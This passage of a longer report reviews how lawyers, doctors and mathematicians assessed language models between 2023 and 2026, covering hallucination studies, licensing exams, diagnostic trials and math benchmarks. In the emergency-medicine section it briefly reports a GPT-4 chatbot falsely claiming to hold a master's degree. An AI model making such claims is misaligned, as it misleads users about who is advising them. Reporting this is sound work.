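In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, a group centred on Stanford, measured how often models invent law, which one brief can't show. They asked general-purpose models specific, checkable questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. The models hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time (*Judge AI*, 2026). GPT-4 had the lowest rate and Meta's Llama 2 the highest.

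The test was harder than most legal work because it asked about randomly chosen federal cases, which rarely appear in training text, and supplied no documents to consult. Minnesota's constitutional law exam, by contrast, covered famous cases, and the prompt sometimes listed them. The same kind of model could therefore produce mostly real citations on the Minnesota exam and mostly false answers about the federal cases. The bar exam's performance test fits this explanation too, since it supplies all the law a candidate needs. Katz's team was surprised by how rarely GPT-4 brought in outside law there.

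Legal publishers built products on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database and then gives the model the documents it finds. Casetext wrote in 2023 of "eliminating" hallucinations this way, Thomson Reuters claimed to avoid them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and Surani tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, registering their plan before they collected the data. The tools did better than GPT-4 on its own, but each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

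These figures include any answer that misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, as well as answers that cited invented cases. LexisNexis had promised only that its citations would lead to real documents, which its tool could still describe wrongly. Thomson Reuters complained that an early version of the study had tested its Practical Law assistant, which it had not designed for researching case law. The researchers then also tested the company's main Westlaw tool, which had the highest error rate of the three.

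### Law students with and without a model

A model's error rate doesn't show whether people do better legal work with it than without it. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, three of the four Minnesota professors, tested this by randomly assigning law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. They timed the students and graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster on every task. It improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students improved the most.

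Schwarcz and other colleagues later ran a similar trial with two newer tools, o1-preview and a legal research product that used retrieval. This time quality clearly improved as well as speed. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) puts the productivity gains at about 30% to over 100% for tasks such as drafting letters and analysing complaints. The students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but included some fabrications. Those who used the retrieval tool included about as many fabrications as students who worked without AI.

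The trials are better evidence about practice than the bar exam because the tasks were closer to a junior lawyer's work and the graders didn't know which tools each student had used. But the trials tested only students, and the best students in the first trial gained little in quality, so experienced lawyers might gain little too. The trials also measured students and models working together, so a student who corrected a model's bad paragraph raised their joint score.

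Martínez had told New York lawyers in April 2024 that AI could speed up research if they verified the cases, but that its skill at drafting was less clear. The trials suggest that drafting was a strength, at least for people who could revise the draft.

### Court records and newer tests

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with invented material from AI. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, leaves out filings that no court has remarked on, so the true number of fabrications is higher. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. They had become less frequent during the year:

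- January to March: 462
- April to June: 435
- July to September: 376
- October to 23 November: 117

At the last rate, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though the most recent count will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. He attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. Meanwhile, more people are using them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students whom firms hire for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Fewer fabrications despite more use suggest that the rate per use has dropped a good deal. Nobody has counted how many filings AI helped to write, so the size of the drop is unknown.

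The total is also weaker evidence about professional work than it appears, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves. A little over 800 involve licensed lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Lee (2026), had listed 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones.

Newer tests look for mistakes of judgement, which a search for the case name won't reveal because the cited cases are real. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, on briefs written by models. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

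Comparisons with experts on other tasks have had mixed results. *Judge AI* cites a 2025 finding that models grade law exams about as well as law professors do. *Silicon Formalism* cites another 2025 finding that models are poorly suited to interpreting legal texts because their training data does not reflect ordinary language.

### Which verdicts survived

The Minnesota professors' verdict has held up best. They graded blind and published the ranks alongside the grades. Lawyers now use models for first drafts, as the professors expected.

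Katz's team was right that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam. In December 2022, Katz and Bommarito had forecast that a model might pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so in under three months. The claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile did not hold up. Illinois Tech's statement that GPT-4 could do complex legal work at least as well as people went well beyond the evidence, since in the first trial GPT-4 mainly saved students time. The forecast that such models would multiply what lawyers can do looks much stronger after the trial with o1-preview.

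The vendors' claims to have removed hallucinations were shown to be wrong within a year. The critics' view that fabrication was a fixed property of the technology has also become less convincing, because the number of invented cases reaching the courts fell in each quarter of 2026 while use was growing.

Writers still cite old figures from both sides. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (August 2026) cited the finding that GPT-4 had outperformed 90% of bar candidates, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (June 2026) said in the present tense that legal research systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. Both figures describe software from 2023 or 2024, so lawyers can't use either to predict what a current model will do.

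## How doctors judged the models

American doctors must pass three licensing exams before they can practise without supervision. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), published on 9 February 2023, reported that ChatGPT had scored at or near the pass mark on all three. On 13 March, in the Fast Company essay *I'm an ER doctor*, the emergency physician Josh Tamayo-Sarver described trying ChatGPT on his own patients' cases. He wrote that its answer about one young woman could have killed her if she had relied on it instead of coming to hospital. Both used the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, as GPT-4 was not released until 14 March.

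### Licensing questions

Kung and colleagues took 376 sample questions that the exam's organisers had published in June 2022, too late to be in ChatGPT's training data. They removed the questions with images and reported keeping 350, though their counts for the three Steps add up to 343. They asked ChatGPT each question in several forms, including the original multiple-choice wording and an open question without the answer options. Two physicians marked each reply as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate.

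The pass mark is around 60%. Whether ChatGPT reached it depends on the treatment of the indeterminate replies:

| Questions and scoring | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, indeterminate replies dropped | 55.8% | 59.1% | 61.3% |
| Original wording, all replies counted | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| Open questions, indeterminate replies dropped | 75.0% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| Open questions, all replies counted | 45.4% | 54.1% | 61.5% |

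Leaving out the replies that physicians set aside raised ChatGPT's score on the original Step 1 questions from 36.1% to 55.8%, which implies that they set aside about 35% of its replies (1 − 36.1/55.8). Human candidates get no such allowance, and with every question counted, ChatGPT would have failed all three Steps in their original form. The description "at or near" the pass mark fits only the more generous scoring, and headlines saying that ChatGPT had passed claimed more than even that scoring supported.

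ChatGPT also gave reasons for its answers, and the reasons matched the answer in 94.6% of replies. In the format that required a justification, the reasons matched 85.1% of the time even when the answer was wrong, so a student looking for contradictions would have missed most of the errors.

GPT-4 clearly exceeded the pass mark. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested it on the same sample exam and a larger set of official practice questions, 2,549 questions in total. It answered about 84% correctly when given only the question and about 87% with five solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored between 49% and 59%. The researchers all worked for Microsoft or OpenAI and so had an interest in the result, but they used official questions and deliberately simple prompts.

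Nori and colleagues kept the questions with images, about one in seven, although their version of GPT-4 could not see pictures. It got 68% to 80% of these right. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn after late or spicy meals and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause, and when the researchers asked how, its answer was that the history was enough without the photograph. That is good reasoning, but the example also shows how strongly the text of an exam question can point to a typical case. The researchers accepted that benchmarks have limits, and expected early uses to be lower-stakes, with an expert checking the work.

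More specialised exams were harder. In July 2023 a team including Andrew Beam, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Kristyn Beam, a specialist in newborn medicine, published a test of GPT-3.5 on practice questions for her specialty's board exam. It got 46% right overall, with 78.5% on ethics and 37.5% on gastroenterology. Kristyn Beam helped grade the answers, and in Harvard Gazette's *These doctors aren’t sweating AI — yet* she admitted that she "wanted it not to do well". Both Beams expected later versions to do better, and Andrew Beam thought that known flaws, including fabrication, would not be problems for long.

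### Questions from strangers

The most widely quoted favourable result came from patients' questions rather than exams. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 questions posted in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply as volunteers, and pasted each one into ChatGPT. Three health professionals then read each question with the doctor's and ChatGPT's replies, unlabelled and in random order. Hiding the source was sensible because people tend to mark an answer down when they believe AI wrote it.

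The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgements. They rated 78.5% of its replies good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the doctors' replies. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

Length accounts for part of the gap. The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. When Ayers and colleagues kept only the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62%. One runner had hit their head on a metal bar, and the doctor replied with only a list of warning signs and advice to rush to an emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The three evaluators rated that reply higher for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 out of 5 against 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which they found much more empathetic.

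The study has two weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. The evaluators were co-authors, and they didn't check the replies separately for accuracy or fabrication. The comparison group was also a poor stand-in for ordinary medical care, since the doctors were answering strangers for free, without medical records or a continuing relationship. The result supports Ayers and colleagues' proposal to use ChatGPT to draft messages for a clinician to edit. It is not evidence that patients who followed ChatGPT's advice would have been healthier.

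### Puzzles from a medical journal

Diagnosis is closer to what most people think of as a doctor's skill. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases in which an expert reasons aloud towards a diagnosis that laboratory evidence then confirms. Researchers have tested diagnostic software on these cases since the 1950s. In *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) gave GPT-4 the text of 70 such cases, up to the point where the expert's discussion began, and asked it for a differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations ranked by likelihood.

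GPT-4's first choice was correct in 27 cases (39%), and its list, which averaged nine items, included the correct diagnosis in 45 (64%). In one near miss, the patient had a heart inflammation caused by *Listeria* bacteria, and GPT-4 put Lyme disease first. Two of the doctors scored every case, and their scores agreed on only 66% of them, so these judgements are somewhat imprecise.

Older programs built for diagnosis had found 58% to 68% of the right answers in similar cases, by a looser measure. GPT-4 roughly matched them though it was not designed for medicine, which is impressive for a general program but not clearly a large advance in diagnosis. Kanjee and colleagues called GPT-4 a promising aid to human thinking, but described their cases as "diagnostic puzzles" that could not replace tests on real patients.

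Danish researchers compared GPT-4 with a medical journal's readers at diagnosing 38 written cases. Hagen reports in *GPT-4 outperformed 99.98% of simulated human readers in diagnosing complex clinical cases* that GPT-4 got 52.7% right and the readers got 36%. Some of the cases had been online since 2017, well before GPT-4's training data ended, so that data may have included some of the answers.

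### An emergency doctor's patients

Tamayo-Sarver worked as an emergency physician and as a vice-president at a health technology company, so he had no professional reason to dislike ChatGPT. After his shifts he removed identifying details from his notes on 35 to 40 patients, pasted the notes into ChatGPT and asked for the differential diagnoses. For about half the patients, its six suggestions included the diagnosis he had reached after full examination and testing.

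ChatGPT's failures were serious. For a 21-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, it suggested appendicitis and an ovarian cyst, among other things, but missed her ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. She didn't know she was pregnant. ChatGPT suggested a kidney stone for a patient whose aorta had ruptured and who later died on the operating table. It identified one brain tumour and missed two.

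In the emergency doctor's test, GPT-3.5 included the right diagnosis among six guesses about half the time. Kanjee and colleagues found that GPT-4 did so 64% of the time, with about nine guesses. They thought their figure compared well with earlier software, while he called his "not good" for an emergency room, where one missed diagnosis in the wrong patient is fatal. The two results are fairly close, so much of the apparent conflict between him and the optimists comes from what each compared the model with.

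Nobody gave Tamayo-Sarver's notes to other physicians to see how many diagnoses they would have found from the text alone, so his essay has no human comparison. Doctors also miss emergencies. An essay from Harvard Medical School opens with an emergency clinic sending a man home with laxatives when his intestine had twisted shut.

He also wrongly thought ChatGPT had answered the exam's classic cases because the answers already existed "in its database". ChatGPT wasn't searching a database, and Kung's questions were newer than its training data. But he was right that most patients are less typical than exam cases, and the heartburn question shows how much a typical case can help.

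Emergency doctors also worried about fabrication. In June 2023 ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, reported that about 70% of 59 references from ChatGPT were invented. It also described a GPT-4 chatbot that gave a sound account of the diabetes drug metformin, then falsely claimed to have a master's degree.

### A prepared case and a live patient

A person comes to an emergency department with a complaint, such as a sore stomach. The doctor has to decide what to ask, notice which answers to doubt, examine the person, choose tests and judge how long it is safe to wait. By the time the doctor writes the case down, they have left out most of the irrelevant facts and looked for the relevant ones, so a large part of the diagnosis is done.

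The early tests gave the models the product of that work, in different amounts:

| Test | What the model received | What people had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions | A short case, usually with answer options | Exam writers chose the facts and made sure one answer was best |
| Reddit questions | The patient's own post, about 180 words on average | Nothing, but neither the model nor the doctor examined the patient |
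| Journal cases | A long account with findings and test results | Doctors investigated the patient, and editors prepared the account |
| Tamayo-Sarver's patients | His notes on symptoms and history | He interviewed the patient and decided what to record |

According to Tamayo-Sarver, doctors often discover a pregnancy only by asking again after a patient says "I can't be". He feared that if a doctor's notes omit a question, a model reading them will confirm the omission. In the ectopic pregnancy case, ChatGPT could have suggested a pregnancy test based on the woman's age and the site of the pain, as a good doctor reading the same notes probably would have. But Tamayo-Sarver had asked it only for possible diagnoses and had not invited it to ask questions.

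A model that doesn't ask a patient questions may still be able to. The physician Bobby Dubois tested AI with a made-up headache, and at first it gave generic replies. When he prompted it differently, it began to collect the information a clinician would want. He concluded that the model had the knowledge but did not use it by default.

Rao (2023) found that ChatGPT was more accurate at final diagnoses than at initial ones, and that its performance improved as it received more clinical information. Chris Williams and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco later tested it on emergency department decisions. ChatGPT would have ordered unnecessary X-rays and antibiotics for some patients and admitted others who did not need a hospital bed (UCSF 2024). Better prompts improved its answers, but not to a doctor's level.

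### Doctors with GPT-4, and GPT-4 alone

The strongest result for the optimists came from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial designed to test whether GPT-4 would help practising doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. In late 2023 the researchers randomly assigned doctors to diagnose cases using either conventional reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. GPT-4 by itself outscored the doctors, including those who could consult it.

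The doctors with access could have matched GPT-4's score by copying its answers, so they must have used it sparingly, prompted it poorly or overruled it when it was right. The scores can't show which. Giving an expert a strong tool evidently does not guarantee that the two together will do as well as the tool alone.

The trial scored diagnostic reasoning on written cases, so marks could depend on how well a doctor explained their reasoning as well as on the diagnosis. That may favour a program that writes everything out over a physician who sees the answer quickly and notes down little. The earlier Reddit study had found that evaluators rated doctors' replies more highly when they were longer. Because the cases were written, GPT-4 never had to win a frightened patient's trust or find a fact the patient had left out. The trial is good evidence that GPT-4 could reason about a case in front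 of it, but it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 or a doctor should see patients.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024) reports another comparison that favoured a model, with Kanjee and Rodman again among the researchers. The results for doctors using a model are more modest and vary with the task. NEJM Journal Watch summarised a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five complex cases based on real patients. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional sources alone. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, found that the models improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy only slightly, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

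### Newer models and real hospitals

By 2025 and 2026 researchers were giving models less of the finished case. Google tested its medical system AMIE on more than 300 of the *New England Journal*'s difficult cases. NEJM Journal Watch reported that AMIE saw only the history of the illness, while board-certified clinicians saw the history and the test results. AMIE still included the right diagnosis in its list more often than unassisted clinicians did. This weakens the objection that models succeed only because the laboratory results reveal the answer, although a physician had still taken the history.

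Microsoft built a system that simulates a panel of experts and works through a case step by step, choosing which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, according to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reported that this was more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The system also chose tests with a lower estimated cost, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

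This result matters more than another exam score because the early evaluations did not have models request information. But the patients were simulated, so the medical tests the system requested returned reliable results, and no patient misremembered a date or hid a pregnancy. The doctors used for comparison were also generalists, who would ordinarily send many complex cases to a specialist.

There is less evidence from actual patients. eWeek cites a March 2025 study of 30 emergency cases in which newer models, including GPT-4o and o1, put the right diagnosis first 60% of the time, compared with 47.8% for GPT-3.5. The difference is about four patients, too few to measure the improvement precisely.

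Researchers at Boston Children's Hospital gave 376 children's rare-disease cases to OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, a reasoning model that searches the literature at length. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Medical AI Can Find Diagnoses Specialists Missed* reported that the model's suggestions led to 18 confirmed diagnoses, or 4.8%. That is a low success rate, but specialists had already failed to solve these cases.

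The tools that have reached clinics tend to work from the clinician's account. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes research in Nairobi on a tool that checks medical workers' notes. A worker still meets the patient first, so the tool depends on what the worker asked.

### Patients on their own

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their medical records.

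Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. They wrote 60 cases across 21 specialties and varied the circumstances of each in 16 ways, producing 960 replies, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). Physicians had used published guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each case. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. According to epocrates, these included a dangerous complication of diabetes and early respiratory failure, while it recognised classic emergencies such as stroke. When a case played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times higher. Some replies mentioned the warning signs but still advised waiting.

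It also recommended too much care. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it told 64% of the patients who only needed rest to do something more, such as book an appointment, though it sent none of them to an emergency room. Its mistakes therefore tended to direct too many people to an ordinary appointment. In 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner with a crisis line appeared only four times.

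These were all written cases, so incomplete information can't be the whole reason for the failures. A model can be much better at naming a disease than at deciding how soon someone must be seen. The 52% comes from cases that the researchers chose and repeated with variations, so it does not estimate how often real users get bad advice.

In real conversations, the patient also has to know what to type. For a study in *Nature Medicine*, researchers gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them consult chatbots. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) concluded from the study that many lay people don't know how to use a chatbot's medical knowledge well. For The Washington Post's *Doctor warns ChatGPT’s medical advice swings from ‘perfect 10’ to ‘scary’*, Robert Wachter, a physician for 42 years, graded a dozen conversations that users had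 made public, and his marks covered the range given in the title.

Bethany Crystal, a New Yorker, woke from a nap with red spots on her legs, and ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation for a bleeding risk. Doctors diagnosed a rare immune disorder. She told her story in a video quoted by WYSU (2026), and thinks she might not have gone to hospital in time without ChatGPT. The same product can produce both her experience and that of Tamayo-Sarver's patient, but neither case shows how often such outcomes occur.

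### The 2023 verdicts in late 2026

The optimists were right about exams. ChatGPT had not really passed in February 2023, but Kung and colleagues forecast that scores would keep rising, and GPT-4 beat the pass mark by more than 20 points the next month. Andrew Beam's forecast about fabrication was too hopeful. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reported on an audit of five chatbots as of February 2025, which found that their references were still poor. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, a researcher said that fake references in the medical literature had grown 12-fold in three years.

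Kanjee and colleagues' cautious approval of models' diagnoses from written cases now looks too cautious. Models have since repeatedly outscored doctors, on harder tests and with less information. Language models can reason through difficult written cases today, and claims that they couldn't were already doubtful when Goh and colleagues ran their trial.

On patient care, Tamayo-Sarver's description has held up better than his explanation. A model that depends on someone else's account can still miss what the account leaves out, and people do now use ChatGPT in place of a doctor, as he feared. He was never against the technology. In May 2023, he said in Business Insider's *See how an ER doctor uses ChatGPT in the hospital* (2023) that it had improved his communication with dozens of patients, and in a later essay he looked forward to AI that would help doctors diagnose and treat. The Boston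 study comes closest to the kind of help he hoped for, because specialists had already examined the children and a suggestion counted only once someone had confirmed it.

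## How mathematicians judged the models

A mathematician can check a proof from the text alone, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or does not, whereas a doctor needs a patient and usually a test to confirm a diagnosis. Mathematicians could therefore judge more reliably than historians or doctors whether a model was right, and their accounts of what the early models could do agree fairly well. They were much worse at predicting how fast the models would improve.

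### Terence Tao, 2023 to 2026

Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He has judged successive models since 2023, and because his judgements are dated, readers can compare them with later events.

Tao (2023), in *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, dated 12 June, wrote that a model could persuasively imitate an expert's answer on research mathematics, but that the answer was often "nonsense when inspected closely". He was used to recognising a hopeless argument by its style before he found the error, but this helped little with a model's text, which he had to read line by line. The nonsense still tended to mention relevant concepts, and with effort an expert could sometimes rework it into a correct and original argument. He was already getting useful hints from GPT-4. When he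 pasted in the first few pages of a recent paper, it produced half a dozen intelligent questions that a specialist might ask at a talk.

Tao also wrote in the essay that he expected "2026-level AI", used properly, to be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" if developers connected the models to internet search, algebra software and formal proof verifiers. A formal proof verifier is a program that checks a proof written in a special computer language, in which the writer can't skip a step because it seems obvious.

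In September 2024 Terence Tao tried OpenAI's new o1 model on a hard problem in complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. He had earlier asked GPT-4 to help write up a proof for the same problem. With a lot of hints and prodding, o1 reached a correct and well-written solution, but it made some significant mistakes and didn't come up with the key ideas itself. Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, (static simulation of a) graduate student". He thought earlier models had been closer to a student who really was incompetent.

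People who quote this verdict usually leave out the words in brackets. They are missing from the copy that Willison (2024) posted on 15 September, so Tao may have added them later. He also apologised for giving the impression that human students could be ranked on a single scale of competence. Students who struggle at first can become very good within a few years, while any one model, including the one he was judging, stays as it is. He expected better models soon, and thought it might take only one or two more rounds of improvement, plus links to algebra software and proof checkers, to reach the level of a competent graduate student. He could see a tool at that level being of significant use in research.

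By March 2026 Terence Tao thought the models were "ready for primetime", because in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". This comes from OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), a company page reporting a conference talk. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the headline, but the page included his reservations. Tao was using AI to search the literature, write code, draw figures, carry out long routine calculations and quickly test whether an idea was worth pursuing. He still regarded the models as assistants rather than peers, and less useful as a source of deep original ideas. He also repeated his 2023 warning that a polished argument can hide a weak step, and proposed Lean, the most widely used language for machine-checked proofs, as the remedy.

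Tao's verdicts reflect what one exceptional mathematician could get out of a model by working with it. Few people could have given o1 the hints it needed, or picked a useful idea out of a page of nonsense. In 2023, other researchers gave the models a fixed set of problems and graded the answers.

### Graded tests from 2023

For *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues assembled 709 prompts, including exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with missing steps, olympiad problems and integrals. They rated every answer themselves from 1 to 5. An answer got 1 if it missed the question completely and at least 2 if it showed an understanding of the question. They set the pass mark halfway between 2 and 5, at 3.5.

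One prompt was to prove that if two sets A and B are compact, then so is A + B, the set of all sums of a point from A and a point from B. In the plane, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges. ChatGPT's answer, which got a 2, was that the statement is false. As a counterexample, it gave a horizontal line segment and a vertical one, whose sum is a solid square, and claimed that the square is not compact. But a square with its edges is compact, so the example fits the statement.

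The version of ChatGPT released on 9 January 2023 averaged 3.20, and the 30 January version, which OpenAI had advertised as better at mathematics, averaged 3.29. The earlier version earned full marks on a quarter of the prompts. It stated facts and filled small gaps well but did badly on graduate-level proofs, olympiad problems and complicated integrals. It almost never expressed doubt, even when it was completely wrong. GPT-4 averaged 4.15 on a representative subset of 170 prompts. It passed every group of questions except the olympiad problems and one chapter of a graduate textbook on functional analysis.

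Frieder and colleagues concluded that the models were "well below the level of a graduate student", and that anyone hoping to pass a graduate exam would do better to copy from an average classmate than to use them. Their main results include no graduate students' marks on the same prompts, so this comparison depends on the researchers' own sense of what such students can do. They also gave the models a single attempt with no follow-up, which is far less help than Tao gave o1. Even so, GPT-4's failure on textbook exercises makes Tao look generous for writing in a 2023 essay that graduate students guided by AI could now produce entry-level papers in less than a day.

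Another Fields medallist, Timothy Gowers, had already suggested a different way to test the models. In a tweet that Frieder and colleagues cite, he called ChatGPT's ridiculous mistakes amusing but thought it more interesting to find out what it could do well. He gave ChatGPT a sketch of a proof, had it work out the missing steps, and thought the result "wasn't bad".

That summer two computer scientists, Davis and Aaronson (2023), tested GPT-4 on 105 problems they had written in mathematics and science at high-school and college level, and reported the results in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time. GPT-4 could pass calculations to Wolfram Alpha, a calculating engine, or write and run its own programs in Code Interpreter. A year later Davis (2024) gave the same problems to o1-preview in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math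 and science problems*. The table shows how many answers were completely right.

| Type of problem | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations with arbitrary, rather tedious details | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Questions that need no calculation | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Calculations of some natural interest | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |
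| Total | 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The middle row makes the 2023 systems look more competent than they were, because 36 of the 53 questions had only two possible answers. Random guessing would get about 18 of those right.

Davis and Aaronson placed GPT-4 with either tool at the level of "a middling undergraduate student", but with a pattern of strengths that no student would have. Both versions correctly calculated the probability that a random 100-by-100 matrix of zeros and ones is invertible, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Both also failed a question about two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. GPT-4 answered that this was impossible, although the lake is more than 100 miles long. The researchers described their test sets as too small and haphazard for firm conclusions.

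Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson suspected that the main obstacle was the connection between GPT-4 and its tools, since the model often phrased its requests to Wolfram Alpha badly. This turned out not to matter much, because o1-preview did far better without Wolfram Alpha after OpenAI withdrew the plug-ins in April 2024. Davis thought o1-preview comparable to a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator. Most of its remaining errors involved picturing how objects are positioned. For example, it did not realise that an astronaut on the far side of the moon cannot see the earth.

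Davis's figures have two weaknesses. He counts 8 wrong answers in the first set but describes mistakes on 10 problems, so the true score may be 22 rather than 24. The questions and answers had also been online for a year, though he doubted that this had helped o1-preview much. Neither weakness comes close to explaining the rise from about 50 right answers to about 90.

Davis and Tao judged o1 within weeks of each other and reached similar conclusions. Davis compared it to a strong undergraduate and Tao to a weak graduate student. Much of the disagreement disappears when experts test the same model reasonably carefully.

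### FrontierMath

As models began to pass exams, Epoch AI looked for problems that would stay hard. In late 2024 it introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original problems developed with over 70 mathematicians, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The problems have definite answers that were meant to be hard to guess. For the top level, Tier 4, Epoch AI had professors and postdoctoral researchers write 50 short research projects. It warned that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

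Models improved slowly at first. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that by September 2025 no model had reached 25% on FrontierMath, though GPT-5 scored 24.83%. An earlier high score by OpenAI's o3 had caused a dispute because it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see nearly all the problems and solutions. Epoch AI kept back only 50 problems for independent testing. Both organisations said a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

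In May 2026, about 18 months after the first problems appeared, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a new system had solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers didn't see them. The system could make unlimited calls to its underlying model, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of models tested under a budget.

This result didn't strictly refute Epoch AI's warning, because the warning covered only "some" of the problems and 25 were still unsolved. A forecast worded so loosely is almost impossible to disprove within a few years. But progress was much faster than most readers would expect from the word "decades".

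Some mathematicians still saw a clear limit. Epoch AI introduced Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto on its podcast as a careful observer, "sometimes skeptical and sometimes enthusiastic". Discussing the hardest problems AI could solve, he put the models at about "the level of a contest problem", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, which dates the interview to January 2026. He added that one could probably get more out of them with some work. The newsletter described this view as obsolete by May.

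### Ten unpublished problems

Contest problems have short solutions that their authors know, and FrontierMath problems have answers to match, but research mathematicians mostly write proofs, which people have to read. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that most of the public debate has been about versions of a single conjecture. In its general form, the conjecture is that some AI tools will soon be able to do some research-level tasks in some fields, at some cost, with some human supervision and some rate of success. Two mathematicians can fill in each "some" differently and appear to contradict each other without disagreeing about any particular result.

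In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians (2026) published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved the answers but had never shared the questions or posted the proofs, so no model could have seen them in training. They kept the answers encrypted while anyone could work on the questions, then released the answers on 13 February.

This first batch produced no official result. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers treated it as a trial run for a formal benchmark, set no rules for how people should use AI on the problems, and did not grade the solutions. For the second batch, they tested four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by academic teams, that call publicly available models many times and combine their work. Expert referees appointed by the organisers graded the proofs.

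One of the academic programs was ProofCouncil. Its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports that the referees judged its proofs of six of the ten problems correct, needing at most minor revisions. A seventh proof made partial progress but needed major revisions, and the referees rejected two others. The program submitted nothing for the last problem because its connection to OpenAI's models kept timing out. Its score is 6 out of 10, or 6 out of 9 excluding that problem.

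This test is a much better basis for judging the models than exam scores, because its problems came from real research and its referees were experts who did not work for the developers. It still covers only part of a mathematician's job, since human mathematicians had already chosen the questions and knew that each had a proof. But it was harder than the textbook exercises that GPT-4 had failed three years earlier.

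### August to November 2026

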